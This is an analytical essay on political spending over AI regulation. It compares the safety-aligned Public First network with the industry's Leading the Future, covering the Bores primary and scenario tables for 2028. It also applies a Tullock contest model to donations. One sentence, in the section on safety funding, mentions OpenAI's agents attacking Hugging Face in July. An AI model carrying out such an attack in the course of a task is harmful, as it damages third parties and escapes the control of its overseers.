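A ratio based on spending also leaves out the money each side saved. According to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in cash in October, and it plans to be active in 2028. Its opponents had to plan for the possibility that it would spend that money.

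### The Bores primary

Public First spent $15 million, more than half of its candidate spending, supporting Alex Bores in a New York House primary. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him. Excluding that race lowers the November ratio of candidate spending from 0.71 to 0.39, the same as the ratio of super PAC receipts.

Bores, a New York State Assembly member, was running for the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Leading the Future made Bores its first target because of his work on the RAISE Act. Think Big, its Democratic super PAC, had spent only about $100,000 in total by the end of 2025. From January to mid-February 2026, it spent $1.2 million against Bores, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026).

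Public First started later. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists a payment of $188,700 for Bores on February 27, and the total for him was below $470,000 at the end of March. The network then spent more than $14.5 million on him in under three months. By the day before the primary, its super PACs had spent $16.6 million on all congressional races, according to OpenSecrets figures cited by the public radio station WYSU (2026). That is only slightly more than the final amount for Bores alone, though the $16.6 million probably omits some late spending.

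Many of the largest personal gifts also came just before the vote. Four Anthropic employees gave a total of $2.15 million to the Public First super PAC between June 8 and June 11, according to the dates in Citation Needed. That super PAC sent $3.3 million to the Democratic super PAC during the quarter, on top of the nearly $10 million from the non-profit.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher on June 23. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1 percent, Bores 35 percent and Jack Schlossberg 11 percent. HR NEWS reports that Governor Hochul, Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported Lasher, and that a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million for him. Bores's opponents therefore had about $18 million in outside help from these two sources, more than the $15 million Public First spent supporting Bores.

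It is hard to know whether the industry's money changed the result. Bores lost by about four points to Lasher, who had the support of much of the local party, and he might have lost anyway. Some observers thought the attacks helped Bores because he could campaign as an enemy of the AI industry. He told The Intercept that "their spending really served to elevate the issue of AI", though a losing candidate has reason to say so. Lasher also supported AI regulation, so the result doesn't clearly show that voters rejected it.

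The primary's effect on fundraising is clearer. A week after the vote, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had not given again by then.

The ten days began before the primary, so some of the $20 million may have come from people who hoped Bores would win. The employees' gifts in early June could not have been a response to his defeat. The fight over his seat seems to have brought in money both before and after the result.

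Public First has an interest in presenting a defeat as a source of strength, so the organisers may have exaggerated how much money the Bores race brought in. But even if it brought in only half of the $20 million, Leading the Future's campaign against Bores raised more for its opponents than it cost.

Little of the new money was spent on federal candidates before November. Sledge calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. By October 26, they had spent much less on the general election, with $7.4 million from Leading the Future and $1.1 million from Public First, a ratio of 0.15. The June donations increased Public First's funds much more than its spending on candidates.

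### Who won

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First supported won, as did 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future supported. Two races were still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. The difference is partly because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without its help. Together, the two networks spent $52.6 million on safe seats, including contested primaries, according to a New York Times count cited by Truthout.

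A group can get a high win rate by supporting favourites and a low one by trying to change close races. Its win rate also depends on how well its party does that year. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which tracks outside spending, found that the largest Republican Senate super PAC put only 3 percent of its general-election money behind winners, while its Democratic counterpart, WinSenate, put 100 percent behind them. The gap reflects a good year for Democrats more than how well either group spent its money.

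Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where it spent more than $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for a Senate seat that had looked safe. Building the Future, its committee for data-centre supporters, put $2.51 million into her race and spent nothing on anyone else, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026).

A candidate a donor backed may win and still not vote as the donor wanted. Donalds won in Florida and then supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) reports that Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, received $1.13 million from Think Big. After his election, he called for "federal guardrails". To measure the money's influence, one would need to know how these politicians would have voted without it, and how many others changed their positions because they feared that what happened to Bores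 would happen to them.

### The broad count

Most of the AI industry's political money did not go through Leading the Future. Public Citizen counted more than $220 million in gifts from AI executives to Trump's super PAC and projects. Including those gifts puts the industry far ahead of AI safety donors.

The comparison below starts with $100 million for Public First and $115 million for Leading the Future. The first figure assumes that Anthropic's second gift was in addition to its first, and the second is the $140 million Leading the Future announced minus the Brockmans' unpaid gift. The broader rows add about $6 million to the safety side for Guardrails Alliance and for direct gifts to candidates from Anthropic and OpenAI staff, and $40 million to the industry side for the money Meta left in its committees.

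| What the count includes | Safety side | Industry side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two networks | $100 million | $115 million | 0.87 |
| Also smaller safety groups, staff gifts and Meta | $106 million | $155 million | 0.68 |
| Also $42 million from AI donors to MAGA Inc. | $106 million | $197 million | 0.54 |
| Public Citizen's $220 million instead of the $42 million | $106 million | $375 million | 0.28 |

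Adding Elon Musk's $445 million to the second row lowers the ratio to 0.18. Adding it to the last row could count some gifts twice, because Public Citizen's total may already include them.

Some of the $220 million paid for things like Trump's ballroom rather than elections, though such gifts may still influence Trump, who decides federal AI policy. The safety side has no comparable relationship with the White House, and Public First's ads cannot easily make up for that.

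The figures for the safety side are incomplete too. Some safety donors surely gave to parties and candidates for reasons unrelated to AI, and the broad count should include those gifts if the donors' wealth comes from AI. But the missing gifts would have to total about $270 million for the safety side to match the industry side in the last row. Known election gifts by Anthropic's founders and staff total only a few million dollars.

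The ratio changes again if the broad count includes only donors whose money clearly comes from AI companies. That would exclude Meta and possibly Andreessen and Horowitz. Without them, the Brockmans' $50 million would be nearly all of the industry side's money. Anthropic and its employees gave at least $44 million, so the ratio would be about 0.88.

For a donor who cares about federal AI policy, the count that includes Trump's super PAC and projects is probably more useful than this stricter one. It includes money that helps determine whether the president blocks or supports new rules, regardless of how the donors made their fortunes. The stricter count is better for predicting what a pro-regulation candidate will face in a primary.

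### Did rising valuations cause the change?

Public First received more as the labs became more valuable, but Leading the Future received all its large gifts before most of the increase in valuations. If higher valuations quickly led to larger donations, both networks should have received more as valuations rose.

| Period | Anthropic's latest valuation | OpenAI's latest valuation | New donations to Leading the Future's super PACs | New money for Public First Action |
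|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2025 | about $350 billion | $500 billion | $51 million | unknown |
| January to March 2026 | $380 billion | $852 billion | $25 million | nearly $50 million by the end of February, including any from 2025 |
| April to June 2026 | $965 billion | $852 billion | almost none | about $30 million |
| July to September 2026 | $965 billion | about $1.4 trillion (sought, not agreed) | none | $20 million from Anthropic |

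Citation Needed lists no large gift to Leading the Future after February 11, 2026. The network's two main sources had settled on $50 million each early in the cycle. Later gains could have led them to give more, but neither did.

Public First's fundraising fits the valuation explanation better. The June surge followed a jump in Anthropic's valuation from $380 billion to $965 billion, but it also coincided with the most expensive AI campaign of the year. These dates alone don't show whether employees gave because they were richer, because Bores was in trouble, or because February's share sale had given them cash.

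Some of the June donors did not work for Anthropic. A University of California employee gave $500,000 to the Public First super PAC, and a Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000. Together they gave about a fifth of the money that the super PAC received from individuals. They may also own AI shares, but their gifts suggest that the campaign attracted donors who had not just made a large gain from Anthropic.

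Anthropic's own gifts are also poor evidence that political giving is linked to employees' wealth, because the company could have afforded $40 million at a far lower valuation.

With only a few numbers, the earlier formula for the resource ratio can easily seem to confirm the link. Between February and June, Anthropic's valuation rose by a factor of about 2.5 and OpenAI's by about 1.7. Assuming exposures of 0.9 for safety donors and 0.67 for Leading the Future's main donors, and constant conversion rates, the formula predicts that the safety side's money would grow by a factor of 2.3 and the industry side's by 1.4. The ratio would then rise by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 1.4 by the announced totals.

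The formula seems to match the measured ratio reasonably well, partly because it predicted too much growth for both groups and the two errors partly cancelled out. Public First's total grew only 1.6 times and Leading the Future's only 1.1 times. The test is also biased against the formula, because the totals include gifts that donors made before their shares rose, and those gifts didn't grow with the shares.

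Public First was also new, and a group that starts with nothing will grow faster than a rival that already has $50 million, even if nobody's shares change in value. Both networks have been through only one election, so no earlier cycle shows how much of this growth was normal for a new organisation.

The industry's spending is the best-supported explanation for at least part of the safety side's growth. Public First's founders created it to counter Leading the Future, Anthropic cited the other side's money when it made its first gift, and the organisers linked the June donations to the attacks on Bores.

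## How the ratio would move under fast progress, slow progress and a crash

If donors on both sides keep giving the same share of their wealth, a boom in AI shares would help the safety side in the 2028 elections and a crash would help the industry side. In the illustration below, the resource ratio rises from 0.87 to 1.02 in a boom and falls to 0.57 in a crash. The ratio would change far more if Anthropic gained or lost ground against OpenAI, and changes in donors' willingness to give could make it move the opposite way.

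### Four paths for AI company values

The scenarios compare the value of AI companies in November 2028 with their value in early December 2026.

- **Faster progress:** AI advances faster than investors expect, and values rise to 2.5 times their starting level.
- **Progress as expected:** Values rise by 20 percent, roughly a normal return on shares over two years.
- **Slower progress:** AI keeps improving but disappoints investors, and values fall by 40 percent.
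- **Crash:** Values fall by 75 percent.

The scenario names are shorthand, because AI can advance quickly while AI companies lose value. In January 2025, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped cut the chipmaker Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in one day. AI had improved, but investors doubted that developers would need so many expensive chips. A strict law or an agreed pause could also make labs less valuable even when AI is already powerful. Donors' wealth depends on the share price, so rapid progress with cheap rival models counts here as the slower-progress or crash scenario.

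Share prices can also rise when progress slows. Anthropic's shares gained 15.9 percent on November 30, 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated stock report. Dario Amodei had recently said that the company would delay training its next frontier model from November to January to improve safety and security. Good revenue forecasts and expected purchases by index funds may have mattered more to investors than the six-week delay.

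### The illustration

The table starts with the $100 million and $115 million that the two networks seem to have raised for 2026. It assumes that safety donors hold 90 percent of their wealth in AI shares, that industry donors hold two-thirds, and that nobody trades unless noted. In the crash, AI shares lose 75 percent of their value. A safety donor who started with $100 would have $32.50 left, $22.50 of it in AI shares, and an industry donor who started with $100 would have $50.

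In the rows that treat the labs separately, all the safety donors' AI shares are in Anthropic. The Brockmans supply a third of the industry side's money and hold only OpenAI shares. Andreessen and Horowitz supply the rest, and their AI investments keep their value overall.

**Illustration, not a forecast: political money for the 2028 elections**

| Case | AI company values | Conversion rates | Safety side | Industry side | Resource ratio |
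|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | unchanged | as in 2026 | $100 million | $115 million | 0.87 |
| Faster progress | up 150% | unchanged | $235 million | $230 million | 1.02 |
| Progress as expected | up 20% | unchanged | $118 million | $130 million | 0.91 |
| Slower progress | down 40% | unchanged | $64 million | $84 million | 0.76 |
| Crash | down 75% | unchanged | $33 million | $58 million | 0.57 |
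| Anthropic gains on OpenAI | Anthropic doubles, OpenAI halves | unchanged | $190 million | $96 million | 1.98 |
| OpenAI gains on Anthropic | Anthropic halves, OpenAI doubles | unchanged | $55 million | $153 million | 0.36 |
| Chipmakers and large platforms gain | both labs halve | unchanged | $55 million | $96 million | 0.57 |
| Faster progress, industry fears new rules | up 150% | industry's rises by half | $235 million | $345 million | 0.68 |
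| Slower progress, industry relaxes | down 40% | industry's halves | $64 million | $42 million | 1.52 |
| Faster progress, safety donors sold half their AI shares first | up 150% | unchanged | $168 million | $230 million | 0.73 |
| Crash, safety donors sold half their AI shares first | down 75% | unchanged | $66 million | $58 million | 1.15 |

The starting amounts are uncertain. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and their major donors before the midterms, but that total combines Anthropic with the companies and investors that oppose it, so it can't be used to calculate the ratio. The starting amounts also don't reflect changes in share prices since donors made their gifts. Anthropic was worth roughly twice as much in early December as in June, so if its shareholders donated the same fraction of their shares'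 value, they would already give more than they did in 2026.

Competition between the labs affects the ratio most because each side's lab wealth is tied to a different company. If Greg Brockman keeps to his decision not to donate, OpenAI's value will matter much less to the industry side. The safety side's funds would still depend on Anthropic, so a few successful OpenAI products could shrink them even in a good year for AI as a whole.

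The money could also go to companies that sell chips or build AI into existing products. If several developers offered equally good models, they would have to cut their prices, and their customers would get more of the benefit. Safety donors would then become poorer, but industry political money wouldn't necessarily grow. None of Leading the Future's large donors is a chipmaker, and a chipmaker that started spending on politics might care more about export rules than about safety laws.

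Meta could refill its existing political committees. If it again left $40 million in them, the ratio in this case would be 0.40, down from a starting value of 0.65 counted the same way. Dustin Moskovitz, a safety donor who made his first fortune at Facebook, would also become richer if he still holds Meta shares.

### Are safety donors really more exposed?

Slow progress could favour the industry because most of the safety side's known potential money is in shares of one or two labs. Andreessen and Horowitz would still collect management fees after a crash, and Meta would still sell advertising. Even if AI didn't fail, two disappointing years could leave safety donors with much less to give while their opponents' other income hardly changed.

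However, safety donors can sell their AI shares. If they moved half of them into cash in 2027, they would have twice as much for politics after a crash as if they had kept them all, but $67 million less in a boom, when the industry side would have $230 million. Tax doesn't change this comparison much, because anyone who funds election ads with shares has to sell them and pay the tax at some point.

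Anthropic's founders have already protected some of their wealth from a fall in the company's share price by raising nearly $2 billion in cash at the listing. They could lose most of their wealth in a crash and still outspend Leading the Future, though they may not feel like giving after losing many billions.

Other insiders face the same choice. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, sold 830,000 shares, 29 percent of his holding, for $75.2 million on November 27, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*. Six days later the same shares would have brought about $25 million more. An employee who wants to fund a campaign in 2028 risks missing a similar gain if she sells early, and losing money in a crash if she waits.

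The industry side may also be more exposed than the table assumes. The Brockmans' wealth is as concentrated as that of Anthropic's founders. In the earlier example of a $10 billion venture fund with half its investments in AI, a 75 percent fall in AI values would leave the fund worth less than $9.4 billion. Its investors would not get all their money back, so the firm would receive no profit share.

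Industry donors might also give less because they had less to fear. To return the ratio to its starting value, they would have to cut their conversion rate by only 13 percent in the slower-progress scenario, and by 35 percent in a crash. But slow progress could make safety donors less worried too. If both sides halved their rates, the ratio would stay at 0.76.

A low industry budget would not always mean the industry was losing. NDTV Profit points out that a federal law has to get through the House, the Senate and the White House, and opponents can stop it at any of the three. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the midterms that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate. If AI became less urgent to voters, the industry could spend very little and still keep the rules it has.

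Money left over from 2026 adds another difference, because cash doesn't fall with AI shares. Leading the Future's network ended the midterms with just over $20 million, according to Stan. *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026) puts the figure at $30 million. The network's non-profit offshoot, Build American AI, had about $50 million in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), but planned to spend millions of dollars on a campaign for data centres.

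That $50 million is surprisingly large, because Leading the Future's announced total, minus its super PACs' receipts and the Brockmans' unpaid gift, is only about $39 million. Some of the network's money may therefore have come from gifts it never announced.

On the safety side, Public First may have up to $37 million left if it raised $100 million and spent $63 million, although it can't use Anthropic's gifts for election work. If the industry side kept $70 million, the safety side kept $37 million, and both saved it all for 2028, the crash ratio would be 0.55, almost the same as in the table. If the industry side had $20 million left and the safety side had nothing, the ratio would be 0.42. In a boom, the same $20 million would matter much less, lowering the ratio from 1.02 to 0.94.

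### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026 and then partly recovered, which gives a first indication of how closely donors' holdings move together. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy stock index, lost more than 11 percent between early October and November 19, according to WGCU. Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value between October 6 and their lowest point, according to CNA's *Nvidia and other AI stocks recover more of their losses* (2026). On December 1, Nvidia's shares were still about 34 percent below their October record.

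The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes the steep drop in November to a leadership crisis at Nvidia, the Democrats' election gains, and worries about circular financing, in which AI companies invest in their own customers. Disappointing AI models were not the main cause, so donors on both sides could have lost money that month without any change in what AI systems could do.

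The gain in Anthropic's shares on their first day of trading, November 19, is weak evidence that the company was immune to the fall. The shares closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the listing price, but companies often set that price low enough for the shares to rise on the first day. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* reports that the company was worth $2.01 trillion at the opening price of $111.50. Someone who bought at that price had lost 13 percent by the close.

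Anthropic may also have lost value before its shares began trading. In early October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* that the listing could value the company at up to $2 trillion. Six weeks later, it listed at $1.5 trillion. But $2 trillion was the highest valuation people thought possible, and demand was strong enough for Anthropic to price its shares above the planned $70 to $78. Still, the listing price doesn't show what investors would have paid before the sell-off.

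The price dropped below $83 in the last week of November but recovered quickly. It closed at $110.76 on December 1 and reached a record of about $123 two days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). At $120 a share, the founders' remaining stakes were worth about $200 billion, compared with $140 billion at the listing price.

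By early December, Anthropic was worth far more than at its listing, while Nvidia was worth far less than in October. This supports treating labs and chipmakers separately. It doesn't show whether safety donors did better than industry donors, because OpenAI is still private and has no daily share price. It also doesn't show how a crash affects political giving, because few donors make large donations in the weeks after an election anyway.

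### What happened when FTX collapsed

One network with similar supporters has already lost its main political donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX and a prominent supporter of effective altruism, gave around $40 million in disclosed political donations in the 2022 election cycle. About $27 million of that went to Protect Our Future, a super PAC that supported Democrats who wanted the government to prepare for pandemics.

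The super PAC spent more than $10 million on a single House primary in Oregon to support Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy and pandemic prevention but had never held office. He finished a distant second. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel ran a related non-profit, Guarding Against Pandemics, which lobbied Congress for more funding.

In early November 2022, a news report revealed that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had created. The token's price collapsed, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX couldn't repay them because it had secretly let Alameda use their deposits. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11, three days after the midterms. Within a week, Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth fell from about $16 billion to almost nothing.

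He had already paid for his 2022 campaigns, so the main political loss was whatever he would have given in 2024. Earlier in 2022 he had talked of spending at least $100 million on the next presidential election, and possibly $1 billion. He had backed away from the higher figure before FTX collapsed, so he might never have given all of that money. His charitable Future Fund had committed roughly $160 million. Its staff resigned as FTX failed, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

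FTX's failure put even past donations at risk. Its new managers asked politicians and campaign groups to return what they had received, because the money might belong to customers. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

Anthropic's shareholders are in a safer position than Bankman-Fried was. Their wealth comes from shares in a company with large revenues, and there is no sign that they are giving away other people's deposits. If the shares fell 75 percent from their early December price, the founders would still have about $50 billion. FTX lost almost everything because of hidden borrowing as well as falling prices. Bitcoin fell by only about a quarter in the week that wiped out Bankman-Fried's fortune.

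The aftermath still fits the concentration argument. No donor of similar size took over Protect Our Future, but the crypto industry still had several companies and investors interested in politics, and they created Fairshake the following year. The industry could benefit from the recovery in crypto prices by the 2024 elections because its political money came from more than one fortune. Public First would be better protected against a similar loss if its unnamed donors hold different assets, but little is known about those donors.

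### Does safety funding depend on the wrong outcomes?

An online forum question, *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, argues that effective altruists will need donations most if AI development goes badly, and that AI shares would probably collapse in the same circumstances. If so, holding lab equity would be the opposite of mission hedging.

The question also mentions the obvious objection that falling AI shares most likely mean AI has turned out to matter less than people expected. Donors would then be poorer, but the problem would also be less urgent. The author rejects this objection by citing "the technical evidence" without explaining what that evidence is.

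Events in 2026 suggest that AI companies can become more valuable while their systems become more dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by September OpenAI was seeking a valuation 64 percent higher than in March. The attack did delay OpenAI's listing, and a more harmful accident might frighten investors far more. But if valuations do rise as the danger grows, safety donors who hold shares in AI companies would have more money when they need it more, which is the aim of mission hedging.

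Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in 2024 that safety groups should prepare for a crash even if AI eventually transforms the economy. Investors expected AI revenue to grow extremely fast, so he thought a single year without revenue doubling could cause a sell-off. He expected other risky assets to fall at the same time, so donors who had spread their money across crypto and technology shares might still lose half of it.

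He estimated the risk from the prices of options, contracts that let people bet on or insure against changes in a share price. By his calculation, these prices implied about a 15 percent chance that Nvidia would lose more than half its value within a year. The estimate was rough, since a reader who used a different measure from the options market got about 5 percent. In autumn 2026, Nvidia lost close to half its value.

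Todd also thought a crash would damage the safety cause politically, because people who had warned about powerful AI would look like alarmists and politicians would feel less pressure to act. In the autumn of 2026, however, investors sold AI shares partly because voters had just elected many candidates who promised stricter rules. Todd's prediction fits a crash that follows disappointing products better than one that follows a political victory for regulation.

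His argument is about whether safety groups can pay their bills, which depends on how much money they have, not on the resource ratio. In the crash scenario, the safety side loses about two-thirds of its money, but the ratio falls by only 35 percent because the industry side loses half. A research group with salaries to pay would feel the whole loss, while a campaign that mainly has to answer the other side's ads would be hurt less.

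One of Todd's readers wanted donors to sell their AI shares because owning them creates a conflict of interest. Todd took the concern seriously but thought selling would cost donors too much. If AI companies grew from 5 percent to 50 percent of the stock market, their shares would do about ten times as well as the market. Donors who held only an index fund would miss more than 90 percent of that return. The difference would be smaller today, because AI companies already make up much more than 5 percent of the market.

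Another reader concluded that someone who thinks rapid progress will almost certainly end in disaster should hold assets that rise when AI shares fall. A fortune would be of little use to her if progress is rapid. She might prefer to be rich if AI shares crash and advanced AI takes longer to arrive, because a political campaign would then have time to work. Most wealthy safety donors now hold assets that fall with AI shares. Whether she is right depends on what a dollar can achieve in each scenario as well as how many dollars there are.

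### Plans for 2028 and the timing problem

Both networks plan to be active in the 2028 elections. Public First Action says in a memo that it plans to make AI a major issue in the 2028 presidential race and in contests for Congress, governor, attorney general and state legislatures. For 2027, it wants federal AI laws that leave states free to make their own rules. It considers Leading the Future's midterm results a serious failure but expects the technology industry to keep spending. Leading the Future has said it will return in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance plans to oppose candidates the industry supports, according to UA.News.

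Anthropic is hiring someone to lead a "presidential engagement" programme to explain AI policy to candidates from both parties and run the company's political funding. Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that he had not seen a company create such a formal programme before, and interpreted it as an attempt to shape or avoid regulation. A permanent team makes further gifts more likely. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion around its listing, so it could pay for them even after a large fall in its shares.

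Smaller groups are preparing too. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic organisation, spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more AI regulation. It is now putting $1.1 million into research on how to talk to voters about AI, according to Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*.

On the broad count, the largest reserve may belong to Trump. MAGA Inc. held more than $164 million in mid-October but spent large sums before election day, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump plans to keep fundraising to shape 2028 GOP* (2026). Trump has said he wants to use leftover money in 2028. If even a third of the October total was left, it would exceed what Leading the Future's super PACs have left. But some Republicans expect donors to turn to the candidates who hope to succeed him.

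Safety donors will have much more cash by then, because the restrictions on selling Anthropic shares end during 2027. That is soon enough if the important decisions come after the next election. But Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some have already promised to investigate technology companies. Senator Ed Markey joked to Miller and colleagues about how many subpoenas technology executives would receive. Congress could write or reject a federal AI law before most Anthropic employees have sold any shares on the stock market.

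Major advances in AI may also come before the election. Anthropic plans to begin training its next frontier model in January, and Riccardi describes new warnings of a phase in which AI will be able to build new versions of itself. If that leads to rapid progress within months, money that arrives in 2028 could come too late to influence the most important rules.

Such a burst of progress could lower the resource ratio temporarily, even if it eventually raised the ratio. Andreessen, Horowitz and Meta could give more within days, while most Anthropic employees would still be waiting to sell their shares. OpenAI's shareholders might have to wait even longer if the company lists late in 2027 and imposes similar restrictions. But Anthropic's founders already have enough cash to pay for several campaigns of the size both networks ran in 2026, so if the safety side runs short of money in 2027, the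 restrictions on selling shares are unlikely to be the main reason.

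## What a change in the ratio is worth to a donor

A donor who wants stronger AI rules can use a simple model of political contests to estimate roughly how much good another million dollars would do in a boom or a crash. If both sides' funds grow by the same factor, the safety side's chance of winning stays the same, but each extra dollar raises it by less. Keeping cash for a boom therefore makes sense only if winning will matter much more by then.

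### The contest model

In 1980 Gordon Tullock proposed a formula for contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize and nobody gets the money back. He was studying rent-seeking, which means spending to gain from government decisions instead of producing something. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, applies the formula to two parties that advertise before an election. For the two AI camps it becomes:

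p = S^r ÷ (S^r + I^r)

Here S is the safety side's spending, I is the industry side's, and p is the safety side's chance of winning. The exponent r measures how strongly money decides the result. If r is 0, spending makes no difference and each side has a 50 percent chance. If r is 1, each side's chance equals its share of the money. As r becomes very large, the side that spends more becomes almost certain to win. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, treats a low r as a sign of a noisy contest, in which luck and other factors matter more than effort.

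Political fights often end in compromise, and the formula allows for that. In Corchón's lobbying example, p is where the final policy falls between what the two sides want. A p of 0.54 would mean a law slightly closer to the safety side's wishes than to the industry's.

If S and I both grow by a factor of k, then k^r appears in every term and cancels, so p doesn't change. The gain from one more safety dollar is the slope of p as S increases:

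gain per dollar = r × p × (1 − p) ÷ S

When both funds grow k-fold, r and p stay the same but S is k times as large, so the gain falls to 1/k of what it was. The good a dollar does also depends on the stakes, meaning how much better things go if the safety side wins. So a dollar kept in cash until both funds have grown k-fold does more good than a dollar spent at the start only if the stakes have grown more than k-fold.

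If the donor instead keeps a dollar in shares that also grow k-fold, it becomes k dollars, each with 1/k of the original effect. She then has the same influence as if she had given at the start, so waiting is better if the stakes grow at all.

### Four cases

The table starts from the two networks' reported 2026 spending and sets r to 1. The last column shows how much the stakes would have to grow for another million dollars to do as much good as it would have at the start.

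| Case | Safety side | Industry side | Safety side's chance | Gain from another $1 million | Growth in stakes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $63 million | $54 million | 54% | 0.39 points | – |
| Both grow fivefold | $315 million | $270 million | 54% | 0.08 points | 5 times |
| Only the industry side grows fivefold | $63 million | $270 million | 19% | 0.24 points | 1.6 times |
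| Only the safety side grows fivefold | $315 million | $54 million | 85% | 0.04 points | 10 times |

More money on the industry side greatly reduces the safety side's chances, but an additional safety dollar keeps about 60 percent of its effect. Money from other safety donors reduces the value of a donation the most. A donor deciding when to give should therefore consider her allies' plans at least as carefully as her opponents'.

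The fivefold drop when both sides grow holds for any r, but the results in the other cases depend on r. If r is 2, another million adds 0.78 points at the start but only 0.16 points once the industry side has grown fivefold, because when money is that decisive, a small donation does little for a side that is far behind.

The industry's behaviour suggests that r is well below 1. At r = 1, another $1 million would raise the industry side's chance by 0.46 percentage points. If the law would cost OpenAI's shareholders $14 billion, as in the earlier example, that gain would be worth $64 million to them, and shareholders acting together for profit would have spent far more than $54 million. They would have stopped at $54 million only if r were about 0.016.

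This is a version of Tullock's puzzle about why companies spend so little on politics, and a low r is only one possible explanation. Each shareholder may hope that others will pay, and Greg Brockman's experience shows that large gifts can cause trouble with employees. Still, the percentage points in the table are probably too high, though the comparison between its first two rows is much more reliable.

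Higher stakes may also attract more money. Corchón calculates that if two rivals valued victory equally and each chose the amount that served it best, each would spend r/4 of what winning is worth. If the stakes doubled, both would spend twice as much, and another dollar would do as much good as before. AI donors don't behave this precisely. But if people on both sides give more because AI has become more important, a donor who saved money for that moment will be giving it when many others are giving too.

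### How well the model fits AI politics

The formula assumes that both sides spend on the same contest. In 2026 most of their candidate money went to safe seats, where it mainly bought goodwill. NDTV Profit says access to lawmakers can help a group block a bill or at least win concessions. One side's gift to a friendly lawmaker doesn't cancel the other side's gift to someone else, so a richer industry side would hurt the safety side less than the table implies. Each extra safety dollar would still achieve less as the safety side grew, because only so many lawmakers are worth supporting.

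The formula breaks down completely when one side stays away. If the industry side spends nothing, a single safety dollar wins with certainty.

It works better for a direct fight such as the Bores primary, in which Public First's $15 million faced about $18 million from two opposing groups. At r = 1, another $1 million would have raised Bores's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. That is four times the effect in the table, but it applies to only one of the 435 House seats.

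Dollars also differ in what they can buy. Jia and colleagues treat money as an input that contestants turn into effort, such as advertisements or meetings with politicians. A million dollars of hard money should buy more advertising than a million in a super PAC, because candidates pay less than super PACs for airtime. Anthropic's restricted gifts should have less effect on an election.

Passing a law is harder than blocking one. The formula can reflect this by giving one side's effort more weight, in a version that Jia and colleagues describe. If each industry dollar counted three times as much as a safety dollar, the safety side's chance at the start would be 28 percent, and giving that side another million dollars would add 0.32 percentage points. That gain would still fall to a fifth of its size if both funds grew fivefold.

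The result changes more if the safety side must win three independent contests, for the House, the Senate and the president's signature. If both sides divide their money equally among the three, the safety side starts with only a 16 percent chance of winning them all. Another million raises its chance by 0.34 percentage points at the start, by 0.03 if only the industry side's funds have grown fivefold, and by 0.09 if only the safety side's have. Compared with a single contest, money is worth much less to a side that is behind and more to a side that is ahead. The actual contests aren't independent, since a popular bill has a better chance at every stage.

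Whoever defends the existing rules has the advantage, and that isn't always the industry. Leading the Future wants a federal law that overrides state laws, and its opponents need to stop it only once. If Congress passed strict rules, the industry would face the same obstacles in trying to repeal them. An early victory could therefore be worth more than a later one.

Jia and colleagues also cover contests that can end in a draw, which in Congress would mean no new law. If the chance of a draw starts at 50 percent and both sides then spend five times as much, it falls to 17 percent, and the safety side's chance of winning rises from 27 to 45 percent. This model seems to describe AI politics poorly, because the industry side often spends money to prevent a new law.

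A fund can influence politicians before anyone spends it. If deterrence matters, S and I should include money in reserve. With the $100 million and $115 million that the two networks seem to have raised, another million adds 0.25 points instead of 0.39. But the same dollar may both reassure a nervous senator in 2027 and pay for ads in 2028. A donor can therefore give early without the network having to spend early, although money the network keeps in cash won't grow with AI shares.

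Political money is a weaker deterrent when voters feel strongly. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, as saying that members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money. If he is right, the industry's fund deters less than its size suggests, and the safety side needs less money to counter it.

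Some activities also need a minimum budget. By one estimate, the AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest safety-focused 501(c)(4) group spent $310,000. At r = 1, another $1 million would raise that group's chance of winning by about one percentage point. At r = 2, it would add less than 0.02 points, because small budgets achieve almost nothing when r is high. At that value of r, an extra dollar would raise the safety side's chance most when it had about 58 percent as much money as the industry.

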